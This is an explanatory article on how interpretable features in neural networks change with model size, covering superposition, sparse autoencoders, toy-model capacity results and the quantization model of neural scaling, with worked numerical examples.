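# How interpretable features in neural networks change with model size

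## Features, and three ways to count them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through long lists of numbers that no engineer wrote. Some combinations of these numbers track properties a person would recognise, such as whether a text is in French, a line of code contains a bug, or a picture shows a dog's snout. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in this way. Finding features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a model's internal computations as well as its outputs.

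A larger network might have more features, different features, or the same features in a form that is easier to read, and any of these changes might be gradual or sudden. Which changes we find depends heavily on what we count.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. The network's width is the length of that list, while its size is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, named for their parameter counts in millions.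 The larger model has almost six times as many parameters but only twice the width (1,024 compared with 512).

Activations are the values that a network computes on a particular input. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which expands a list of activations into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. One common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

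A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of such a space. A feature need not lie along an axis. On the usual picture it is a direction *w*, an arrow of length 1, and when the feature is present with strength *f* the network adds *f* times *w* to the activation. With several features present, the activation *h* is a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

One reads a feature back by taking the dot product of *h* with *w*, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. As part of the evidence for this picture, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite an old result about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In this example, gender and royalty behave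 like directions. Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Features would be easy to count if each had its own neuron. Some do, such as the curves detected by neurons in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1. These neurons are called monosemantic because they respond to one feature and little else. Elhage and colleagues report that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons there are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

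The leading explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature disturbs the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Put three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

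w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 2. The activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference. ReLU sets them to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0, the correct feature values. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

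If the first two features are active together, each with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), and no method of reading can distinguish this from no feature being active. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The example also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first coordinate goes up with feature 1 and down with features 2 and 3, so someone studying that coordinate alone would see it respond to all three.

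Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions, turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. A high share of polysemantic neurons is weak evidence about how many features a network holds.

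### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions that nobody knows in advance, researchers have to estimate them. The standard approach is dictionary learning, which means finding a large set of directions such that every activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. Most groups do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first.

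An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and produces a list *z*, usually much longer than *x*, in which nearly all entries are zero. This list is the sparse code, and its entries are the latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the steps are these, with *E* and *D* as matrices and *b* and *c* as constant offsets that the SAE learns:

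z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version *x̂*. The second part is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all entries of *z* times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the loss small.

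The three directions from before can serve as a dictionary of three latents, used for both encoder and decoder, with the offsets set to zero and λ to 0.1. For the activation (2, 0.1), the encoder's dot products are 2, −0.91 and −1.09. ReLU turns these into the code (2, 0, 0), which the decoder maps to (2, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.1² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.21. The penalty pulls every active latent toward zero, so the code (1.95, 0, 0) has a slightly lower loss, 0.2075, even though it describes the activation less accurately.

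Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty partly because of this shrinkage. Their TopK rule keeps the *k* largest latents and sets all others to zero, and they train on reconstruction error alone. For the activation (1, 0.8), ReLU would leave two latents on, at 1 and about 0.19, while TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the first.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. These had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each dictionary fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

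### Data features, network features and latents

Papers on this subject report numbers of "features" that refer to at least three different things.

The data contain features whether or not any network represents them. Nobody has a list of the features in human language, but researchers who create artificial data choose its features. Elhage and colleagues built inputs from 20 features and trained a tiny network to compress them into five dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the experimenters made the features sparser (active less often), the network represented more than five, although the data still had 20.

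Network features are those that a given trained network represents. The number of these features is what matters for questions about model size, but it is unknown for real networks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the unknown "network features", which they assume exist, from the "dictionary features" that an SAE learns, which they hope will match them.

Latents are the units of the dictionary, and the researcher chooses how many there will be before training starts. Templeton and colleagues also call these units "features", so the word refers both to what researchers are looking for and to the parts of the tool they use to find it. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but 65 per cent were dead, meaning that they did not activate once over a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live latents, compared with roughly 1 million in their smallest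 dictionary for the same model.

The number of latents can grow while the network's features stay the same. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, using artificial activations that lie on a circle in a plane. The circle is a single feature that takes a continuous range of values, like the time on a clock face. They trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on these activations. Each SAE covered the circle with arcs, one per latent, and the larger SAEs divided it into shorter arcs and got a slightly lower loss. Someone who counted latents would report 4, 8 and 24 features, even though the activations had only one feature in each case.

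The effect can be severe in simulation. When the most common feature was of this continuous kind and all others were simply on or off, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, because most latents subdivided the common one. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real dictionaries behave this badly. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping and the dictionaries did not tile the shape. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that a dictionary with infinitely many latents and *k* = 1 could spread its latents densely through the space and reconstruct everything perfectly while revealing no structure.

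Two further results are evidence against treating each latent as one feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across starts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs on trained models, both on reconstruction and on automatic ratings of how well a short description explains each latent, so finding many readable latents does not establish that the network learned many features.

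### What a change with size would look like

A comparison between a small and a large network can be misleading if something else varies with model size, usually dictionary size or length of training. A study that uses a larger dictionary for its larger network will find more latents there, but the difference in dictionary size alone may explain the increase.

Features can change with model size in number, kind or quality, and each change can be smooth or stepwise. The number of features a network represents could climb steadily as parameters are added, or stay level over a range of sizes and then jump. A change in kind is a change in which concepts are present. It would be stepwise if the concept "sarcasm" were unreadable in every network below some size and fully readable in every network above it, and smooth if the accuracy of reading it rose gradually from chance. Quality is how cleanly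 a feature can be read, meaning how much interference it suffers or whether its neuron or latent responds to one concept or several. Interference could fade gradually as networks widen, or a feature could move abruptly from a shared dimension to one of its own.

The total number of features can grow smoothly with model size even if each feature appears suddenly. For example, if a thousand features each appear at a different model size, the count will follow an almost perfectly smooth curve.

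Many of the curves in this field are power laws. A power law is a relation of the form

y = c · xᵃ

where *c* is a constant and *a* is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c + a · log x, so on logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line with slope *a*. The practical way to read the exponent is to ask what happens when *x* doubles: *y* is multiplied by 2ᵃ, wherever on the curve one starts. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary fully on GPT-2 small, an early language model, grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. Doubling the latents therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens, and ten times the latents about four times as many. An exponent of 1 would mean growth in proportion, and anything between 0 and 1 means growth that falls behind.

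Errors usually shrink with size, so their exponents are negative. If an error falls with exponent −0.5, halving it requires four times as much of whatever is on the horizontal axis. Sometimes the error levels off above zero. Researchers then add a constant *e*, so that y = c · xᵃ + e, and the line on the logarithmic plot flattens as *y* approaches *e*. Gao and colleagues needed such a constant to fit their reconstruction errors well, and suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise that a dictionary can hardly capture. A pure power law is a natural description of gradual change because it has no threshold, though the caveat about totals illustrated by the thousand features still applies.

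### The dispute over what a feature is

Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the word's meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Defining a feature as a direction makes it possible to compute with features, and both SAEs and probes (simple classifiers that detect a named concept from activations) rely on this linear definition. Barez and colleagues judge that it fits some concepts but not others, and treat it as a useful approximation. They define a feature more loosely, as a "geometric structure" in activation space, but also require that the structure both predict the concept and causally affect how the network expresses it.

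*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) instead defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. Elhage and colleagues object that this kind of definition excludes too much. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, had learned to detect a chemical structure that no chemist has described, it would be odd not to call that a feature. The objection is especially relevant to scale, because a definition tied to human concepts could make a growing network appear to lose features when it had only gained some that people cannot name.

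The causal demand suggests a third view, in which a feature is a unit of the network's computation that later layers use. This is a strict requirement, because a property can be readable from activations and fit a description in words very well even if the network doesn't use it, as Shi and colleagues stress.

Elhage and colleagues define a feature differently, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes that neurons respond more cleanly to single properties as networks grow, at least eventually, and whether they do is one of the questions a study of model size should test.

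Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) present the strongest challenge to the view that every feature is a single direction, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They allow a feature to have several dimensions if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A place's position counts as two features because latitude and longitude vary independently. The days of the week are irreducible, at least approximately. Engels and colleagues found the seven days arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. By intervening on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use it to solve problems such as which day falls a given number of days after Monday.

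The choice of definition changes the count. Engels and colleagues count the circle as one feature. Counting single directions gives two, because it takes two to span the circle's plane, and counting human concepts may well give seven. An SAE is likely to represent the same circle with a cluster of latents, and how many depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

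## How many features fit in a network of a given width

The clearest results about width come from toy networks trained on artificial data, because experimenters know how many features the data contain. In these networks, the number of features that fit depends on how many are active at once and on whether the network has to compute with the features or only store them.

### A toy network with a narrow middle

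The five-dimensional network that Elhage and colleagues trained on 20 features is one instance of a simple design. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a higher *S* means sparser features. A matrix *W* compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is the width and is smaller than *n*. The same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, Wᵀ, reads the features back:

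h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. Training sets the offsets *b*, while the experimenters choose the importance Iᵢ, which weights errors on feature *i*. After training, a column length close to 1 means the network represents the feature, and a length close to 0 means it does not.

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever the feature occurs, but keeping it causes interference with others. Without the ReLU, interference always raises the loss by more than keeping extra features lowers it, so the best network gives each of the *m* most important features its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest. With the ReLU, superposition lowers the loss if the features are sparse enough. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative offset lets it remove small positive interference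 too.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of the width each feature takes up. They divide the squared length of a feature's column by the sum of the squared projections of all columns, including that one, onto the feature's direction. For the three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example, this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 of a dimension per feature, and the three shares add up to 2, the width. Shi and colleagues explain that the shares can never add up to more than the width *m*.

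In networks with 30 dimensions trained on data with 400 equally important features, each represented feature often took up exactly half a dimension, because features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. At a fixed sparsity, the number of features a network represented grew in proportion to its width, as long as the data had many more features than the network had dimensions.

A network can abruptly gain or lose a feature as the sparsity or importance of its features changes. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and a single dimension, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store them in opposite directions. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best arrangement switches and the second feature's column abruptly changes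 length. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without offsets and found that the best weights change smoothly along part of the boundary between arrangements. The width was fixed at one dimension in these experiments, so they are not evidence that features appear or disappear abruptly as model size changes.

### Why overlap shrinks as width grows

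If we pick two random vectors of length 1 in a space of *m* dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis 1. The dot product is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's *m* coordinates add up to 1, and every direction is equally likely, so each square is 1/m on average. The typical size of the dot product is therefore 1/√m.

The root-mean-square overlap between random directions is about 0.032 at width 1,000 and about 0.016 at width 4,000. Quadrupling the width halves the overlap and cuts the squared overlap, which matters for a squared-error loss, to a quarter. When there are many more directions than dimensions, arranging them carefully hardly reduces the overlap below that of random directions. For example, the Welch bound implies that any 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at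 least about 0.031.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, the errors they cause have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a total of about √100 × 0.032 = 0.32 at width 1,000 and about 0.16 at width 4,000. An error of 0.32 is tolerable when reading a feature that is either 0 or 1, but not by a large margin.

The number of directions that fit in a network grows exponentially with width if each pair only has to overlap by less than some fixed amount. Explanations of superposition often cite this fact, but it is little guide to how many features a network can use. As Shi and colleagues stress, keeping every pair of directions apart does not guarantee that the features can be recovered from a sum of them. Recovery also depends on how the features are read. If at most *k* features are active at a time, the width must grow almost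 as fast as *k* squared for one fixed linear map to read every such combination accurately. A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a width that grows only in proportion to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### More features, or less interference

Extra width could give a network room for features it previously dropped, or it could separate features it already had. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, built a version of the toy network in which they could produce either effect. They removed the importance weights and let features differ in frequency instead. Feature *i* is active with probability pᵢ, and when active it takes a random value between 0 and 2.

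Liu and colleagues controlled how many features the network represented by varying weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step. With strong weight decay, the columns of rare features shrank to nothing and the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the technique, pushing every column towards length 1, the network represented all the features with overlapping directions (strong superposition). Varying this setting moved the network between the two regimes for a wide range of feature frequencies.

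Under weak superposition the loss comes from the features that the network has dropped. In the ideal case it keeps the *m* most frequent ones, and the loss is

L = (4/3) × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_n)

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. If frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^α and α above 1, this sum falls roughly as m^−(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13 per cent. If the frequencies follow some other curve, the loss is not a power law either. The quantization model, a theory in which networks learn indivisible pieces of knowledge one at a time, leads to the same law.

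Under strong superposition nothing is missing, and the loss comes from interference. When feature *j* is active, it adds the overlap of directions *i* and *j* to the reading of feature *i*. The loss squares that error, and squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, so

L ∝ 1/m

and doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues obtained approximately this law for frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and along a straight line.

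The exception is a very skewed distribution. Only about m²/2 directions can all have the smallest possible overlap with one another, and any further features have larger overlaps that do not shrink with width. When α exceeds 1.5, these rare features dominate the loss, which then falls as m^(−2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues explain both extremes, but they observed the switch between them rather than deriving it.

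A wider network has more features to interpret when superposition is weak, but the same features with less interference when superposition is strong.

Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in the strong regime. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The directions they studied were the rows of the language model head, the final matrix, which has one row per token and turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

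L = C/m^a + constant

where the constant absorbs whatever does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that strong superposition implies. For Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they combined a published exponent for parameter count with the relation between parameters and width, and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

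This is decent evidence that interference limits how well these models separate tokens, but weak evidence about features in general. The vocabulary fixes the number of rows in the head at one per token, whatever the model's width, so this test could hardly have found that wider models represent more features. Shi and colleagues also point out that measurements on the head do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

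The exponent has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theoretical model in which loss falls as 1/m because many parameters do the same job and their noise averages out, although they argue that it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

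### From partial to full representation

Liu and colleagues chose the regime through weight decay. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the width and observed which regime the trained network ended up in. In their main experiment, the data had n = 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of E = 50 active in each input.

Because columns can have any length, counting the represented features requires a rule for the short ones. Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio,

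r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of column *i*. If three columns have length 1 and all others have length 0, then r = 3²/3 = 3. Adding a fourth column of length one half gives r = 3.25²/3.0625, or about 3.45, so a half-length column adds a little less than half a feature to the count.

In narrow networks the columns split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and the other with substantial lengths. The features were statistically identical, so the data don't determine which ones a network drops, and two networks of the same width could well drop different ones. The represented group grew with width until it included all 10,000 features. Even before that point, the number of represented features *r* was always larger than the width *m*, so a network that represents only some of the features still stores them in superposition.

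The width at which the last features come in follows from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to E/n, regardless of width. Representing it costs interference, which is roughly proportional to (E²/nm) × log(n/E) and therefore falls as the network widens. The costs become comparable when

m ≈ E log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For the main experiment this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. Elhage and colleagues had already derived the same expression from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, where it is a lower limit on the width that recovery requires. Guo and colleagues showed that trained networks begin to represent everything at a width that grows in the same way.

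The formula also shows that the number of features a wider network can add depends heavily on how rare they are, which is why "how many features fit" has such different answers. Suppose the critical width doubles from 265 to 530. If the added features are as common as the existing ones, *E* grows in proportion to *n*, and the wider network has room for 20,000 features with 100 active at a time. If all features instead become rarer so that *E* stays at 50, the logarithm can double, and *n* can rise from 10,000 to 2 million. These figures assume that all features in a network are equally frequent. Guo and colleagues found that when frequencies are uneven, the network represents the rarest features last and needs more width to represent them all.

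They describe the change from partial to full representation as a continuous phase transition. The curve of the represented fraction r/n against width rises to 1 and stays there. It has no gap, so a network slightly narrower than the critical width already represents nearly everything. But the curve has a corner at the critical width, and the loss scales differently on either side. Well below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on width and grows in proportion to *E*. Well above it, the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly as *E* squared.

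Similarly, a heated magnet's magnetisation fades smoothly as the temperature rises and is zero above a definite temperature. The corner in the loss curve is sharp only in the limit of very large systems, and is somewhat rounded in any real network. Still, someone who measured only narrow networks would see the loss fall gently and could badly misjudge what happens at larger widths. The smooth total loss also hides the all-or-nothing split between individual features.

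### Computing with features takes more room

So far the networks only had to return the features they were given. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, for example combining "this text is French" and "this text is about cooking" into "this is a French recipe".

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could serve 20 features if no two features shared a neuron. When features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were, and the networks approximated the absolute value for more features than they had neurons.

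The published limits for larger computations concern logical ANDs, outputs that are true when two given input features are both active. Shi and colleagues review bounds by Adler and Shavit (2024), who derive the lower bound by counting. Suppose a single network design must be able to output *d* different ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters. There are d! orderings, so specifying one takes about d log d bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width *m* has about m² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least about d log d, so the width must be at least of order √(d log d). Adler and Shavit also constructed networks of width of order √d × log d that compute these ANDs when at most two inputs are active at once, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

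Storing *d* such outputs without computing them, with a fixed number active at a time, takes a width of order log *d*, so the number stored can grow exponentially with width. The number of outputs computed under these conditions can grow only about as fast as width squared, so doubling the width allows at most about four times as many.

The limit applies to designs flexible enough to handle every ordering, and a single fixed task can need less width. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues also report, showed that one layer can make all pairwise ANDs of *n* features readable at once. Each neuron in their construction receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. To read a particular AND, one averages the neurons connected to both of its inputs. If the inputs are in superposition, a width of order √n is enough, apart from logarithmic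 factors and a factor for the permitted error. That is below Adler and Shavit's bound for the same number of outputs, which doesn't apply here because the list of outputs is fixed in advance.

When each input has its own axis, the width in Hänni and colleagues' construction grows only as the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, this power is about 25 billion (using base-2 logarithms), far more than the number of features.

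It is less clear whether training finds solutions of this kind, and Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over one test. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features, and got a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the setup had mixed an extra linear term into the target, and that the advantage vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also removed the term and found that, under squared error, the network handled only half the features. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, the network handled all 100, with each feature spread over five to seven neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 features.

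### The same parameters with half the neurons

The bound on computation depends on a network's number of parameters, but storage depends on its width, and networks with the same number of parameters can have different widths. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, bases an argument on this difference.

A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its width squared times its number of layers. A network of width 1,000 with 40 layers therefore has about as many parameters as one of width 2,000 with 10 layers, since both products are 40 million. Katta counts each layer's width as its number of neurons, which gives the first network 40,000 neurons and the second 20,000. According to a 2020 study of scaling by Kaplan and colleagues, performance depends only weakly on shape when the parameter count is fixed, so the two networks should perform about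 equally well. If they have also learned the same features, the second must hold twice as many features per neuron.

Katta sees a conflict here. In the compressed-sensing formula, the number of features per neuron depends on how sparse the features are, and sparsity is a property of the data, which both networks share. The same features cannot be sparser in one network than in the other. Katta concludes that two popular claims cannot both be true, namely that superposition within layers is a complete account of how networks represent features, and that equally good networks trained on the same data learn identical features. (Rosetta neurons, which match across independently trained models, bear on the second claim.)

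The conflict is weaker than Katta suggests. Compressed sensing gives a maximum density for packing features, and the deeper network may be well below it. In the full-representation phase that Guo and colleagues describe, networks of different widths hold the same features at different densities, and the denser ones have more interference. Katta also divides the features evenly among the layers, as if each feature belonged to one layer, although the residual stream can carry a feature through many layers.

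Counts of features per neuron can mislead in studies of scale. Two models with the same parameter count can differ by a factor of two in neurons, so the number of features per neuron may change even when model size does not. Katta speculates that features might be spread across layers, or that their number might grow with the square of the width. Quadratic growth is close to what Adler and Shavit's bound allows for computed features.

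### What toy networks cannot tell us about language models

Applying the critical-width formula to a language model requires the number of features in its data and the average number active at a time, but nobody knows either. Taking both from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet (roughly E = 300 and n = 12 million) gives a critical width of about 3,200, up to the unknown constant. Language models commonly have widths of a few thousand, so this estimate can't show which side of the transition such a model is on. The estimate is also unreliable because counts of latents depend on the dictionary.

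The toy networks differ from language models in other ways that could matter. They mostly reconstruct their own input through one narrow layer, while a language model predicts the next token through dozens of layers. Their features are mostly independent, whereas features of text often occur together. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiments of Elhage and colleagues and found that even changing the activation function made the conditions for superposition look quite different. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the detailed geometry and the sudden rearrangements they saw during training would.

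Some evidence from language models does fit the partial phase. Sarkar and Deka (2026), cited by Guo and colleagues, trained narrow "student" networks to imitate a language model. When a student's width fell below a critical value that followed the E log(n/E) formula, its loss levelled off at a floor. Sarkar and Deka attribute this floor to features the student had discarded. This suggests that narrow networks can lose features outright, although networks trained to imitate a larger one may differ from those trained directly on text.

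Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would eventually disappear with scale, remain a constant share of the represented features, or increase. The answer depends on how quickly features become rarer and less important after the most useful ones. If useful features ran out, a wide enough network could give each one its own dimension. But language seems to have a very long tail of rare features. They note that language models know about people who probably come up less than once in a million tokens, and each such person may be a feature that a somewhat wider network could add.

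## Theories in which features are learned one at a time

If language has a very long tail of rare features, a larger network always has more to learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of learning around this idea. In the theory, networks learn quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Quanta differ from features because one quantum may involve several features. Continuing the sequence "7, 8, 9" may be a single skill, for example, but a network that has it probably represents several features of the text, such as that it contains numbers and that they are rising. A network with more quanta should therefore have more features, though the theory does not specify the ratio between them.

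### From discrete steps to a smooth curve

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a large text. As models grow, this average falls smoothly, while some particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues wanted a theory that allows both, and they start from three premises:

- **Discreteness.** Prediction breaks down into separate quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned.
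- **Order.** Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Performance then depends only on how many quanta a network has learned.
- **Power-law use.** The share of predictions that rely on quantum number *k* is proportional to k^−(α+1), with α above zero.

To derive a loss curve, suppose that each prediction relies on just one quantum, and that its loss is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network with the first *n* quanta still pays the extra b − a on every prediction that needs a later one:

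L − a = (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ constant × n^−α

This is the same kind of sum that gave the loss from dropped features under weak superposition.

With α = 1, the most common quantum accounts for 61 per cent of predictions, the next for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. Suppose the loss on a prediction is 1 bit if its quantum is unlearned and zero if it is learned. The average loss is then 0.058 bits after 10 quanta, 0.030 after 20 and 0.015 after 40. Each doubling of the number of learned quanta roughly halves the loss, and for other values of α it multiplies the loss by 2^−α. After n quanta, learning one more removes only about α/n of the remaining loss, so single steps soon become too small to see in the average. With α = 1 and a million quanta learned, the next step removes about a millionth of the remaining loss.

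To relate quanta to model size, Michaud and colleagues also assume that every quantum occupies the same number of parameters. A network with twice the parameters then holds twice the quanta, and the loss above its floor falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. Rare quanta need far more text, so the number learned grows only as the amount of data to the power 1/(α+1). With α = 1, doubling the data gives about 1.4 times as many quanta.

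These derivations treat one resource at a time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that they do not determine a unique law for parameters and data together, and that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. Increasing network size while keeping the training text fixed could therefore stop adding quanta because the text has too few examples of the next ones.

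### Sparse parity, where the quanta are known

Michaud and colleagues first tried the theory on artificial data. In their task, called multitask sparse parity, an input has 500 control bits, of which exactly one is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and the answer is the parity of three task bits particular to that subtask. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the bits 1, 0 and 1 give 0. The network has to learn from examples which three bits matter. Knowing only two of them doesn't help, because the third flips the answer half the time, so each subtask is close to all-or-nothing by design.

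The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4, and the networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. As network size increased, the average loss fell approximately as a power law. Each subtask had a rough threshold size below which networks failed at it and above which they succeeded, and more frequent subtasks generally had lower thresholds. The results for size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

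The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve in a trained network. But the data were designed to have discreteness and power-law use, so the experiment is not evidence that language has these properties.

### The search for quanta in a language model

For language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. The average loss of the six smallest followed a power law in model size with exponent −0.083. The researchers left out the largest model, which did not fit. If this exponent reflects the frequencies of quanta, doubling a model's size reduces the loss by about 6 per cent, and halving the loss requires about 4,200 times as many quanta.

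Losses on individual tokens are most often near zero, and more so in larger models, but their distribution does not have two peaks. If every token relied on a single quantum, there should be one peak for tokens whose quantum the model has learned and another for tokens whose quantum it has not.

The curves for single tokens were also mixed. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it benefits from many. Suppose a token benefits from eight quanta, which networks learn at eight evenly spaced sizes. Its loss falls in eight separate steps, but a curve plotted from only seven models will appear to fall gradually.

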